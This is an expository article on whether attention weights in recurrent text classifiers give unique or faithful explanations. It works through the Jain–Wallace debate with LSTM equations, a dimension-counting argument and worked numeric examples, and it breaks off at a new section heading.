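# Whether attention weights give unique explanations in recurrent text classifiers

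## Recurrent text classifiers and the weights they assign to words

A text classifier is a program that sorts documents into fixed categories, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews. A recurrent classifier reads the document word by word and carries information forward. Many recurrent classifiers have an attention mechanism, a small component that gives each position in the text a non-negative number called its attention weight. The weights sum to one and set how much each position contributes to the prediction. Since there is one weight per word, developers can print the text with the heavily weighted words shaded darker. Readers easily take this heat map as the reason for the prediction, and researchers have disputed since 2019 whether this is justified.

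A standard example in this dispute is a film review discussed in *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). The reviewer wondered after fifteen minutes whether to leave the theatre, but watched to the end and called the film "a waste of time". A trained classifier gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and its attention weights highlight the word "waste". Jain and Wallace then searched for a very different set of weights that would leave the output unchanged, and found one that highlights "was". They changed nothing else in the model, and the prediction was again 0.01.

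Randomly shuffling the original weights among the words of the same review also changed the prediction little, by a median of 0.006. The original weights agreed poorly with a measure of how sensitive the output is to each word, with a rank correlation of 0.29, where 1 would mean full agreement.

If the model gives the same answer with its attention on "was", it is unclear how the shading on "waste" explains the model's output of 0.01. Jain and Wallace conclude that the first heat map is misleading, because "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, reply that attention can provide an explanation even if it is not the only one. To judge between these views, one has to know what the weights multiply.

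### From words to a prediction

The model in both papers is a single recurrent layer with one attention layer on top. It is trained only on the classification task, with no extra regulariser to shape its hidden states or weights. Later work compares its modifications against this base model.

Let the text consist of the words $x_1, \dots, x_T$. The model first looks up each word in a table of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words:

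$$e_t = \mathrm{emb}(x_t)$$

Jain and Wallace use 300 numbers per word. At this stage "was" has the same vector wherever it occurs.

The embeddings then pass in order through a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with an internal store, the cell $c_t$, that persists from word to word. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, write out the update at position $t$:

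$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f e_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i e_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o e_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \\
\hat c_t &= \tanh(W_c e_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c) \\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \hat c_t \\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$. The vector $f_t$ scales down what the cell already held, $i_t$ scales what the new word adds, and $o_t$ scales how much of the cell shows in the output $h_t$, which is the hidden state at position $t$. The previous hidden state appears in the first four lines, so $h_t$ depends on every word up to and including $x_t$.

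A bidirectional LSTM runs a second network, with its own parameters, from the last word to the first, and joins the two outputs at each position:

$$h_t = [\overrightarrow{h_t}\,;\,\overleftarrow{h_t}]$$

From here on, $h_t$ means this joined vector. Jain and Wallace use 128 numbers per direction, so their $h_t$ has 256 entries, each of which depends on the word at position $t$ and the words on one side of it.

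The attention layer reduces each hidden state to a single score $u_t$. Additive scoring sends the hidden state through a small neural layer, while dot-product scoring compares it with a vector $q$, the query:

$$u_t = v^\top \tanh(W_a h_t + b_a) \quad \text{(additive)} \qquad\qquad u_t = \frac{q^\top h_t}{\sqrt{m}} \quad \text{(dot-product)}$$

The number $m$ is the length of $h_t$, and $v$, $W_a$, $b_a$ and $q$ are trained. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues report in their survey of the debate, *Is Attention Explanation?*, that the two rules generally give the same results. In question answering, the query comes from the question, but a film review has no question, so $q$ is a trained parameter that stays the same for every text. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, find this counterintuitive, since different texts would seem to call for different information. In their experiments,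 though, a fixed query worked as well as one that varied with the text. The starting values of $q$ mattered more. With their software's default values, dot-product attention always ended up uniform, and it became selective only when they drew the starting values from a standard normal distribution.

A softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(u_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} \exp(u_j)}$$

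Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for a three-word text, for example, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model then adds up the hidden states in these proportions and passes the sum to a linear decoder:

$$s = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t \qquad\qquad \hat y = \sigma(w^\top s + b)$$

The result $\hat y$ is the predicted probability of the positive class. The decoder receives $s$ and nothing else about the text.

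Training fits all these parameters together to make the predicted probabilities match the labels. Each label records only whether a review is positive, so nothing in the training signal specifies which words should receive weight. Any pattern in the weights is a by-product of learning to predict the labels.

### Why a hidden state is not its word

A heat map shades the word $x_t$ in proportion to $\alpha_t$, but $\alpha_t$ multiplies the hidden state $h_t$, which contains some information from the whole text. In the film review, the word "was" occurs twice, both times before "waste of time". The right-to-left half of the LSTM has therefore already processed "waste" when it reaches either "was". The hidden state there may carry that information, so a model with its attention on "was" could still be relying on "waste".

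Jain and Wallace suspect that the trouble arises because the model computes attention from hidden states that any word may have influenced, while the heat map presents the weights as if they applied to the original words. Tutek and Šnajder say, more mildly, that a weight pertains to a word in context. Mohankumar and colleagues go further and suggest that hidden states may summarise the context instead of representing their own words. Wiegreffe and Pinter, however, note that a word usually has a noticeable effect on its own hidden state. The degree to which $h_t$ reflects $x_t$ can thus differ from one trained model to the next. Jain and Wallace also built a model without recurrence, in which each $h_t$ is a simple transformation of $e_t$ alone, so the weight on a hidden state can safely be read as a weight on its word.

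Recurrent networks are no longer the usual choice for text classification. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, describe the transformer, an architecture built from attention layers, as the de facto standard for modelling sequences. Attention over LSTM states is still used, and *Enhancing Game Review Sentiment Classification on Steam Platform with Attention-Based BiLSTM* (2026) credits it with making a classifier easier to interpret. The findings of Jain and Wallace, and of the papers that answered them, concern a single attention layer on top of recurrent states and may not hold for the many layers of a transformer.

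### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that two qualities of an explanation must be kept separate. An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if a human reader finds it convincing. Their example is a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but misdescribes the model, the judge will rely on reasoning the model did not use, and Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this may be the worst case.

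The heat map with "waste" shaded is plausible because most people would point to the same word if asked why the review is negative. But these people know nothing about the model, so their agreement is not evidence that the map is faithful. The second map looks odd, but that does not show it is unfaithful, since a classifier may well depend on positions that no reader would choose.

Jain and Wallace ask whether attention weights are faithful, meaning that they indicate why the model made its prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter answer that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on which kind of explanation one wants, and that the criticism doesn't undermine work that uses attention to offer plausible rationales. They seem right, but they concede a lot, since someone who shows a heat map to debug a model or justify a decision is usually claiming more than plausibility.

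Authors do not always distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Tutek and Šnajder first describe a faithful measure as one that represents the true reasoning behind a decision. They then illustrate this with an imaginary oracle that divides words into relevant and irrelevant ones, using a human reader's judgement as the standard. Jacovi and Goldberg would call this a test of plausibility, because people cannot tell by looking at an explanation whether it matches what happens inside a model.

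### Measuring how far predictions and weights move

The comparison between "waste" and "was" involves two distances. The distance between the predictions should be small for the second set of weights to count as an alternative, and the distance between the sets of weights should be large for that alternative to be interesting.

For predictions the literature uses the total variation distance (TVD), half the sum of the absolute differences between two predicted distributions. If $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ under the original weights and $p'_k$ its probability under the new ones, then

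$$\mathrm{TVD}(p, p') = \tfrac12 \sum_{k} \left| p_k - p'_k \right|$$

Suppose a model gives a review probabilities of 0.01 for positive and 0.99 for negative, and new weights change these to 0.03 and 0.97. Each probability changes by 0.02, so the TVD is 0.02, half the sum of the two changes. With two classes, the TVD always equals the change in the probability of either class. Jain and Wallace allow a TVD of up to 0.01 for text classification, so these new weights would not qualify as alternative weights.

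For attention the usual measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). It compares each set of weights with the average of the two, $\bar\alpha = (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}[\alpha_1 \,\|\, \bar\alpha] + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}[\alpha_2 \,\|\, \bar\alpha], \qquad \mathrm{KL}[p \,\|\, r] = \sum_t p_t \ln \frac{p_t}{r_t}$$

If a three-word text has weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, changing them to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gives a Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) of about 0.01. Swapping the first two weights instead gives 0.31. The JSD reaches its maximum, the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693), if one set puts all the weight on the first word and the other puts it all on the second. This maximum is the same for texts of any length.

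The JSD does not depend on what the words mean. Moving weight from "waste" to "terrible" counts as much as moving it to "was", although the first change gives another sensible explanation and the second gives a strange one. Tutek and Šnajder point out that a high JSD cannot distinguish these two kinds of alternative unless one knows which explanations of the text are plausible.

### The six datasets

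Most of the experiments use Jain and Wallace's versions of the same six English-language datasets, each with two classes. The last two consist of hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a database of health records. The lengths are Jain and Wallace's figures, in tokens (words and punctuation marks).

| Dataset | Task | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| SST | Positive or negative sentence from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 19 |
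| IMDB | Positive or negative film review | 179 |
| AG News | World or business news article | 36 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Baseball or hockey post | 115 |
| Diabetes | Summary with or without the diagnosis code for diabetes | 1,858 |
| Anemia | Patient with acute or chronic anemia | 2,188 |

The base model does well on most of these datasets. Jain and Wallace report F1 scores from 0.79 on Diabetes to 0.96 on AG News. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The datasets also differ in size and class balance. 20 Newsgroups has only 1,426 training texts, while AG News has 60,000. In Diabetes, only 1,353 of the 7,734 training summaries have the diagnosis code.

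Results from different papers are not strictly comparable, even on datasets with the same name. Tutek and Šnajder used Jain and Wallace's training and test split, but they report different average lengths (234 tokens for IMDB and 164 for 20 Newsgroups) and an IMDB vocabulary three times as large. They also widened the LSTM to 150 dimensions per direction, so that a hidden state has 300 dimensions, the same as an embedding. Mohankumar and colleagues leave out AG News, add reviews from Yelp and Amazon, and report accuracy where the others report F1. The LSTM in their equations reads only from left to right, and in such a model the hidden state at "was" could not contain anything about a later "waste".

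## How many sets of weights give the same prediction

The film review with "waste" and "was" has at least two very different sets of attention weights that give a probability of 0.01. The model's equations show how many more there must be. This argument doesn't depend on experiments, so it holds for every trained model of this form.

### The final logit is an average

The logit is the number that the logistic function turns into a probability, here $z = w^\top s + b$. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and a logit of −3 to about 0.047. Since $s$ is a weighted sum of hidden states and the weights sum to one, the constant $b$ can move inside the sum:

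$$z = w^\top \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t + b = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t \,(w^\top h_t + b) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t z_t, \qquad z_t = w^\top h_t + b$$

The per-token logit $z_t$ is the score the classifier would give if all the attention were on position $t$. The final logit is therefore the attention-weighted average of the per-token logits. Tutek and Šnajder write the prediction this way. Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, use the same decomposition without the constant $b$ and call the terms token-level polarity scores.

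A prediction thus depends on both the weights and the per-token logits, but a heat map shows only the weights. Sun and Lu's experiments suggest how much the logits can contribute. They mostly studied a model without recurrence, in which words typical of positive or negative texts acquired polarity scores of the matching sign and neutral words stayed near zero. They also trained versions that divide the attention scores by a large constant before the softmax, which makes the weights almost equal. On IMDB, accuracy was 89.2% with a constant of 10 and 89.3% with a constant of 10,000. On SST it fell only from 82.2% to 79.6%. Sun and Lu explain that the polarity scores of informative words grow large enough for a nearly plain average to work. Each version was trained separately, so the experiments did not change the weights of an already trained model, but they show that a classifier can do well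 with weights that give little information about which words matter.

### Counting the free dimensions

An invented three-word review, "boring but short", has per-token logits of −4, −2 and 0 and attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so its final logit is −2.0 − 0.6 + 0 = −2.6. Moving 0.1 from "boring" and 0.1 from "short" to "but" changes the weights to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, but the logit is still −1.6 − 1.0 + 0 = −2.6. Moving any other equal amounts from "boring" and "short" to "but", or back the other way, also leaves the logit unchanged, as long as every weight stays above zero. The possible weights form a line segment from (0.3, 0.7, 0) to (0.65, 0, 0.35), excluding its end points.

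The same reasoning applies to a text of $T$ words. There are $T$ weights to choose, and the requirement that they sum to one removes one degree of freedom. Keeping the logit at $z$ removes another, unless all the per-token logits are equal, in which case every average of them is the same. The set of weights with exactly the original prediction is

$$\Big\{\alpha' : \ \alpha'_t > 0,\quad \sum_t \alpha'_t = 1,\quad \sum_t \alpha'_t z_t = z \Big\}$$

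and it has dimension $T-2$, or $T-1$ if all the $z_t$ are equal. The condition $\alpha'_t > 0$ does not reduce the dimension. A softmax makes every weight strictly positive, so a small enough step in any of the remaining directions keeps them all positive.

With $C$ classes, each position has $C$ logits. The predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between the classes' logits, so keeping the probabilities fixed imposes at most $C-1$ conditions on the weights. The set of weights that give the same prediction therefore has dimension at least $T-C$.

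For a binary classifier, the weights are never exactly unique if the text has three or more words. An average IMDB review has 179 words, which leaves 177 free dimensions. Training changes the per-token logits, and with them the orientation of the set of weights that give the same prediction, but it cannot change the number of words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter make this argument informally under the heading "Existence does not Entail Exclusivity". They observe that a binary classifier combines 179 numbers from an average IMDB review into a single number, so they are not surprised that Jain and Wallace could find other weights. They also note that shuffling the weights changes the predictions more in question answering on CNN news articles, where there are many possible answers. This fits the bound of $T-C$, though that task also differs from film reviews in other ways.

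*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives a proof closely related to the derivation. It covers the weights that leave the whole output vector of one attention component in a transformer unchanged, a stricter requirement than leaving one logit unchanged. If the component works with vectors of length $d_v$, the set of alternative weights has dimension at least $T - d_v - 1$. In BERT, the transformer studied in the paper, $d_v$ is 64, so the proof guarantees alternatives only for texts longer than 65 tokens.

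The hidden states in Jain and Wallace's recurrent classifier have 256 entries, so this stricter requirement leaves at least $T-257$ dimensions of alternative weights. An IMDB review of 179 words is too short to have any guaranteed alternatives of this kind. It has 177 dimensions of weights that give the same prediction only because the decoder reduces 256 numbers to one. A Diabetes summary of 1,858 words has at least 1,601 dimensions of weights that produce exactly the same $s$, and therefore the same prediction with any decoder.

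Brunner and colleagues also point out when the argument fails. A weight close to zero can hardly decrease, which limits how the weights can change, and if one position has a weight of exactly 1, there may be no other weights that give the same prediction. In the binary classifier, this happens if that position alone has the lowest (or highest) logit, because moving any weight to another position then changes the average. A softmax never gives a weight of exactly 1, but attention mechanisms that allow exact zeros could have unique weights on some texts.

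*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts weights as an alternative only if the scoring step can produce them. This excludes weights that would give the same prediction arithmetically but that the model could never compute. For a single text, the requirement is usually easy to meet. With dot-product scoring, the query $q$ has 256 adjustable entries, and keeping one prediction fixed places one condition on them. Meeting the requirement for many texts at once is much harder because the model uses the same query for every text.

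### Existence, distance and relevance

Saying that attention weights are not unique can mean that some other weights give the same prediction, that very different weights do, or that weights on irrelevant words do. Both sides of the dispute switch between these meanings, and whether the weights are unique depends on which one is meant.

The count above shows that alternative weights exist for every text of three or more words, so their existence cannot distinguish a model whose heat maps are informative from one whose heat maps are not. Jain and Wallace apply a more demanding test by measuring how far the weights can move from the original, in JSD, while the prediction stays within a tolerance. Their film review example also raises the question of whether the highlighted words are relevant, since the new weight falls on "was".

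Many alternative sets of weights are harmless because they still give a sensible explanation. Tutek and Šnajder remark that redistributing weight within the same set of words produces infinitely many of these. They do not show that the prediction stays the same, but this follows from the dimension argument. If all the weights are fixed except those on three relevant words, those three can still vary along at least one dimension without changing the prediction. A review that calls a film "dull", "lazy" and "overlong" therefore has infinitely many sets of weights that differ on these three words and give exactly the same probability.

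Whether the weight can move to irrelevant words depends on their per-token logits. An average always lies between the smallest and largest of the numbers averaged, so nearly all the weight can move to a group of words without changing the prediction only if the final logit lies within the range of that group's logits. If the prediction is allowed to change slightly, the final logit can also lie just outside that range.

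### A four-word review

Suppose the review is "a dreadful little film" and the weights are 0.05, 0.85, 0.05 and 0.05, so the heat map shades "dreadful". The alternative swaps the weights of "dreadful" and "film". The JSD between the two sets of weights is about 0.43, over half the maximum. The table gives two possible sets of per-token logits for this text and the effect of the swap under each.

| Pattern | a | dreadful | little | film | Final logit | Probability of positive |
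|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar logits | −3.0 | −3.4 | −2.9 | −3.1 | −3.34 → −3.10 | 0.034 → 0.043 |
| One decisive word | 0.1 | −4.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −3.405 → −0.365 | 0.032 → 0.41 |

With similar logits, the swap changes the probability by 0.009, which is within Jain and Wallace's tolerance of 0.01. The change stays within that tolerance even when nearly all the weight moves to "film", at a JSD of about 0.59. The heat map would then shade almost nothing but "film".

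With one decisive word, the same swap raises the probability to 0.41. To stay within the tolerance, the probability may rise only to 0.042, which corresponds to a logit of −3.12. The best substitute for "dreadful" is "film", with a logit of −0.2. If "dreadful" keeps a share $a$ of the weight, then

$$-4.0\,a - 0.2\,(1-a) \le -3.12 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a \ge 0.77$$

For this text, no alternative set of weights has a JSD above about 0.07, and all of them give "dreadful" the most weight. Some still give exactly the same prediction. For example, weights of 0.03, 0.85, 0.08 and 0.04 also give a logit of −3.405.

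The tolerance matters more here than one might expect. If the prediction had to stay exactly the same, "dreadful" would have to keep at least 0.80 of the weight with similar logits and 0.84 with one decisive word, which is hardly a difference. The dimension is 2 in both cases as well. The two patterns come apart only because 0.01 is a generous allowance when the per-token logits lie close together and a strict one when they don't. A simple inequality expresses this:

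$$|z' - z| \;\le\; \big(\max_t z_t - \min_t z_t\big)\cdot \tfrac12 \sum_t |\alpha'_t - \alpha_t|$$

The last factor is the amount of weight that moves, which is 0.8 in the swap. The final logit can change by at most this amount times the spread of the per-token logits, so if the spread is tiny, no rearrangement changes it noticeably.

A recurrent network can easily produce similar logits across positions, because information about a word such as "dreadful" reaches the hidden states of its neighbours. Tutek and Šnajder show a sentence where most positions in the base model have nearly the same probability as the whole sentence, and Mohankumar and colleagues reason that high conicity makes predictions insensitive to the weights. Positive texts in the Diabetes dataset look closer to the case where one word is decisive, since a few words seem to determine the prediction.

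As with "was" and "waste", the logit at "film" may be −3.1 only because the LSTM has processed "dreadful". An alternative set of weights that puts its weight on "film" is therefore evidence against interpreting attention weights as word importance, but it does not show that the model did not use "dreadful".

### What a confident prediction hides

Under the logistic function, a small change in the logit changes the probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)$ times as much. This factor is a quarter at $p = 0.5$ and about a hundredth at $p = 0.01$. A fixed tolerance on the probability therefore allows the logit to move further when the probability is near 0 or 1 than when it is near 0.5.

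| Original probability | Original logit | Logits within 0.01 of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | −0.04 to 0.04 |
| 0.10 | −2.20 | −2.31 to −2.09 |
| 0.03 | −3.48 | −3.89 to −3.18 |
| 0.01 | −4.60 | anything below −3.89 |

The film review's output is 0.01, where the tolerance sets no lower limit on the logit. Putting all the weight on a position with a logit of −4 would pass the test, and so would putting it all on one with a logit of −12. If nearly all the weight is on "was", the per-token logit there must be about −3.9 or lower, but the unchanged output doesn't otherwise show how "was" compares with "waste".

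When the classifier is very confident, changing a word's weight can have a large effect on the logit but barely register in the TVD. If "dreadful" has a per-token logit of −12 and the other three words have −6 each, swapping the weights of "dreadful" and "film" moves the final logit from −11.1 to −6.3. This change is larger than the one that took the probability to 0.41 in the earlier table, yet the probability rises only from 0.00002 to 0.002.

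The probability is a reasonable measure for checking only whether the classifier's answer would change. For studying what the model relied on, it would be better to report the change in the logit as well, because a small total variation distance (TVD) may reflect similar per-token logits or just a very confident prediction.

### Fewer alternatives, or a single representative

A regulariser, an extra term in the training objective, can change the hidden states and therefore the per-token logits. It can pull the logits of neutral words towards zero and leave those of informative words far from it, so that large changes to the attention weights alter the prediction more. This shrinks the set of alternative weights that keep the prediction within the tolerance, but it cannot reduce that set to one, because the set's dimension depends only on the number of words and classes. The sensible test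 for such a method is to measure how far the remaining alternatives can differ from the original weights and which words they can emphasise.

Another way to obtain uniqueness is to keep the model unchanged and choose one set of weights from all those that give the same output. Brunner and colleagues subtract the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and call the remainder effective attention, which can contain negative numbers and need not sum to one. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, use a slightly different projection, efficient attention, that does keep the sum at one. They argue that it is also never negative and is therefore a probability distribution.

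A three-word text is enough for a counterexample. Suppose the per-token logits are 0, 1 and 2 and the attention weights are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, so the final logit is 0.15. The projection gives weights of about 0.76, 0.33 and −0.09, which sum to one and preserve the final logit, but the third is negative.

A more serious difficulty is that, for a binary classifier, the projection can be calculated from the per-token logits and the prediction, without the attention weights. It always has the form $a + c\,z_t$, where the constants $a$ and $c$ are chosen so that the numbers sum to one and reproduce the final logit. In the example, the middle word's value rises from 0.05 to 0.33 only because its logit lies in the middle. Naim and Asher are right that two sets of weights with the same output share one representative after projection, but in this model that representative does not show how the attention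 layer distributed its weight.

### Where other mathematical analyses agree

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analyse a classifier with a single attention layer and no recurrence. They compare its weights with two kinds of explanation computed after training. Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to each word's embedding. LIME removes words at random and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in the output. The classifier may have several attention components side by side. With just one, their formula for the gradient is

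$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t \left[ W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{z_t - z}{\sqrt{d}}\, W_k^\top q \right]$$

Here $z_t$ is the per-token logit, as above, $z$ is the final logit, $W_\ell$ is the last linear layer, and $d$ is the length of the query $q$. The matrix $W_v$ turns an embedding into the vector that the attention layer averages, and $W_k$ turns it into the vector that the layer scores. The expression is proportional to $\alpha_t$, which helps explain why attention weights and gradients agree to some extent. But the bracket also contains the last linear layer and the difference $z_t - z$, which a heat map of the attention weights doesn't show.

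Lopardo and colleagues show that, for long texts, the importance LIME assigns to a word is roughly proportional to $\alpha_t z_t$ minus the same product for the placeholder that replaces the word. Both results agree with the decomposition, in which an attention weight has a definite effect on the prediction only together with a per-token logit. They also show why attention weights cannot indicate which class a word favours, since the weights are never negative and the direction comes from the logit. In one review that they examine, "popular" has the highest attention weight, but no other method ranks it highest, and LIME counts "questionable" against a positive verdict.

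They add that a weight has no influence if its per-token logit is zero. The product $\alpha_t z_t$ is then zero whatever the weight, but the weights must sum to one, so giving such a word more weight leaves less for the others. In "a dreadful little film", where only "dreadful" is decisive, "little" has a logit of zero, and moving weight to it from "dreadful" pulls the prediction towards 0.5.

The output on any single text can leave the attention weights undetermined, but a model's outputs on all texts may still determine the rule that generates them. *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026) proves that, for networks made only of softmax attention layers, the outputs on all possible inputs determine the parameters that produce the attention weights, apart from exceptional parameter values and different ways of writing the same combined matrices. One exception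 arises when a layer makes all the token vectors identical. The parameters of later layers then have no effect on the output, much as attention weights have no effect when all per-token logits are equal. The theorem does not cover recurrent classifiers.

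## Alternative weights found in trained models, and what they prove

Every text of three or more words has alternative attention weights, but how far they can differ from the original weights depends on the per-token logits that training produces. Jain and Wallace measured this distance in trained models with two experiments. They used test texts from the six classification datasets, along with tweets about drug reactions, question-answering tasks and natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In both experiments, they computed the hidden states once and changed only the attention weights.

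### Shuffling the weights

In the first experiment, Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled the model's attention weights among the positions in each text. They passed the new weighted sum of hidden states to the decoder and measured the total variation distance (TVD) between the new prediction and the original. They did this 100 times for each text and kept the median TVD.

A small median change in the prediction is informative only if the original weights were uneven. Shuffling nearly equal weights hardly alters them, so the prediction should barely change. When one word holds most of the weight, almost every shuffle of a long text gives that weight to another word. Jain and Wallace therefore plotted the median change against the largest attention weight in each text.

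The median change in probability after shuffling the attention weights depends on how much the per-token logits differ. In the four-word review "a dreadful little film", the large weight starts on "dreadful", and three in four shuffles move it to another word. The median change is about 0.01 if the four logits are similar and about 0.4 if "dreadful" is the one decisive word.

Jain and Wallace found many texts with a large top weight and a small median change. Shuffling the weights for such a text makes little difference to the prediction, even though someone looking at its heat map would conclude that a few words account for the prediction. However, as many as 49 of the 100 shuffles could change the prediction a great deal without affecting the median. Random shuffles are also weak evidence of how far the weights could move if someone chose them on purpose.

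### Searching for the most distant weights

In the second experiment, Jain and Wallace used an optimiser to look for weights as different as possible from the original. Let $\alpha$ be the original weights and $p$ the original prediction. The search looks for $k$ alternatives $\alpha^{(1)}, \dots, \alpha^{(k)}$, with predictions $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(k)}$, that maximise

$$
f = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha) + \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha^{(j)})
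\qquad \text{subject to } \ \mathrm{TVD}(p^{(i)}, p) \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } i
$$

The first sum rewards distance from the original weights, and the second rewards distance between the alternatives so that the search does not return $k$ copies of the same set of weights. The tolerance $\epsilon$ is 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, where there are more possible answers and small changes to the probability of each can add up to a large TVD.

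Gradient-based optimisers do not handle strict limits well, so Jain and Wallace replaced the limit with a penalty:

$$
\text{maximise} \quad f - \frac{\lambda}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \max\big(0,\ \mathrm{TVD}(p^{(i)}, p) - \epsilon\big), \qquad \lambda = 500
$$

Jain and Wallace's paper has a plus sign in front of the penalty, but the sign has to be a minus if the whole expression is to be maximised, because a plus would favour alternatives that break the limit. The penalty is zero inside the tolerance and rises steeply outside it. In a search for a single alternative, exceeding the tolerance by 0.0014 subtracts about 0.7, as much as the largest possible JSD could add. Some results may still exceed the tolerance slightly, so Jain and Wallace discarded those alternatives and recorded the largest JSD among the rest.

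Jain and Wallace present these maximum JSDs as histograms and give no overall percentage. The histograms have mass near the upper limit of 0.69, and they report that they could often find maximally different weights that hardly changed the output. In their eight example pairs of heat maps, the prediction changes by 0.001 to 0.006.

A JSD near the maximum is weaker evidence against an explanation if the original weights were flat. In a text of 179 words with equal weights, moving all the weight to one word gives a JSD of 0.68. But the original heat map highlighted nothing, so the new one does not contradict any explanation. Texts with a large top weight provide a better test. Jain and Wallace expected very different alternatives to be harder to find for these texts, and they were, but only slightly. Every dataset contained texts with a high top weight and a very different alternative.

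The optimiser may miss the most distant weights, so the recorded JSDs are lower bounds on the maximum. The search can show that a distant alternative exists, but it can't rule one out.

Jain and Wallace also report that attention weights do better on these tests in their model without recurrence. That model has the same number of free dimensions, so the difference must come from the per-token logits and the weights that training produces. This fits their suspicion that recurrence causes the problem.

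### Where a few words decide

On the Diabetes dataset, the results depend on the predicted class. When the model predicts that a discharge summary has the diagnosis code, shuffling the weights changes the prediction a lot, and the search finds only alternatives with a low JSD. When the model predicts that the code is absent, the search again finds very different weights.

Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words indicate the positive class with high precision, and that the prediction drops when those words lose their attention weight. This would explain the asymmetry. Particular words may indicate a diagnosis, but none indicate its absence, so in a negative summary the weight can move from one uninformative position to another. Tutek and Šnajder saw the same effect in a more extreme form. Every change they made to the trained weights on this dataset reduced the F1 score to 0, which means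 the model no longer recognised any positive summaries.

Jain and Wallace call the positive Diabetes cases an exception to the rule. These cases show that a recurrent classifier with ordinary attention can pass the test.

### From unchanged predictions to unfaithful explanations

The argument that Jain and Wallace build on these results has roughly this form:

1. A faithful explanation changes when the grounds of the prediction change.
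2. Very different attention weights leave the prediction unchanged.
3. So the original weights do not explain the prediction.

The first premise is hard to deny because it is close to the definition of "faithful". But it is about the grounds for a prediction, while the second premise is about the prediction, so the conclusion follows only if an unchanged prediction implies unchanged grounds.

In their analysis of how researchers test faithfulness, Jacovi and Goldberg call this missing step the prediction assumption. It states that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. If so, a method that gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg classify Jain and Wallace's experiments as relying on this assumption, but leave open whether it is valid.

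In some simple cases, different attention weights can produce the same prediction and each still explain it faithfully. Suppose a review calls a film "dull" and "overlong", each of these words has a per-token logit of −4, and every other word has a logit of 0. A model that puts 0.85 of its weight on "dull" and 0.05 on "overlong" gives exactly the same prediction if those two weights are swapped. After the swap, the prediction depends mainly on "overlong" instead of "dull", and the heat map shows this change, as a faithful explanation should.

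Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the same point with an example. Suppose a model predicts from age and criminal history whether someone will be arrested again. Because both correlate with race in the datasets she has studied, a second model could make most of the same predictions from race instead. The two models' outputs would mostly match, but for different reasons.

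The alternative that highlights "was" in Jain and Wallace's film review example may be the opposite case. If the model still relies on "waste" through the hidden state at "was", the heat map changes but the basis for the prediction does not, which is a real failure of faithfulness. Both cases produce a high JSD and a low TVD, so the search cannot distinguish them.

Jain and Wallace recognize part of this problem. They note that the search may find alternative explanations that are also plausible, in which case attention would give sufficient reasons for a prediction but not all of them. They consider this acceptable in some settings and problematic in others.

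The second premise is true of many texts, though not of positive Diabetes summaries. It is also weaker than it looks for very confident predictions, where a small TVD can correspond to a large change in the logit. And it covers harmless alternatives as well as troubling ones. Tutek and Šnajder assume that several good explanations of one decision can coexist, but they worry about alternatives that put most of their weight on words that seem irrelevant to the task.

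The experiments do establish that one cannot conclude that the model made a prediction because it attended to the text in a specific way, as Jain and Wallace say towards the end of their paper. This claim is more modest than their title, but it matters in practice because a user who sees "waste" shaded may well infer, wrongly for many texts, that the verdict would have been different without the weight on that word.

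### Weights without the module that computes them

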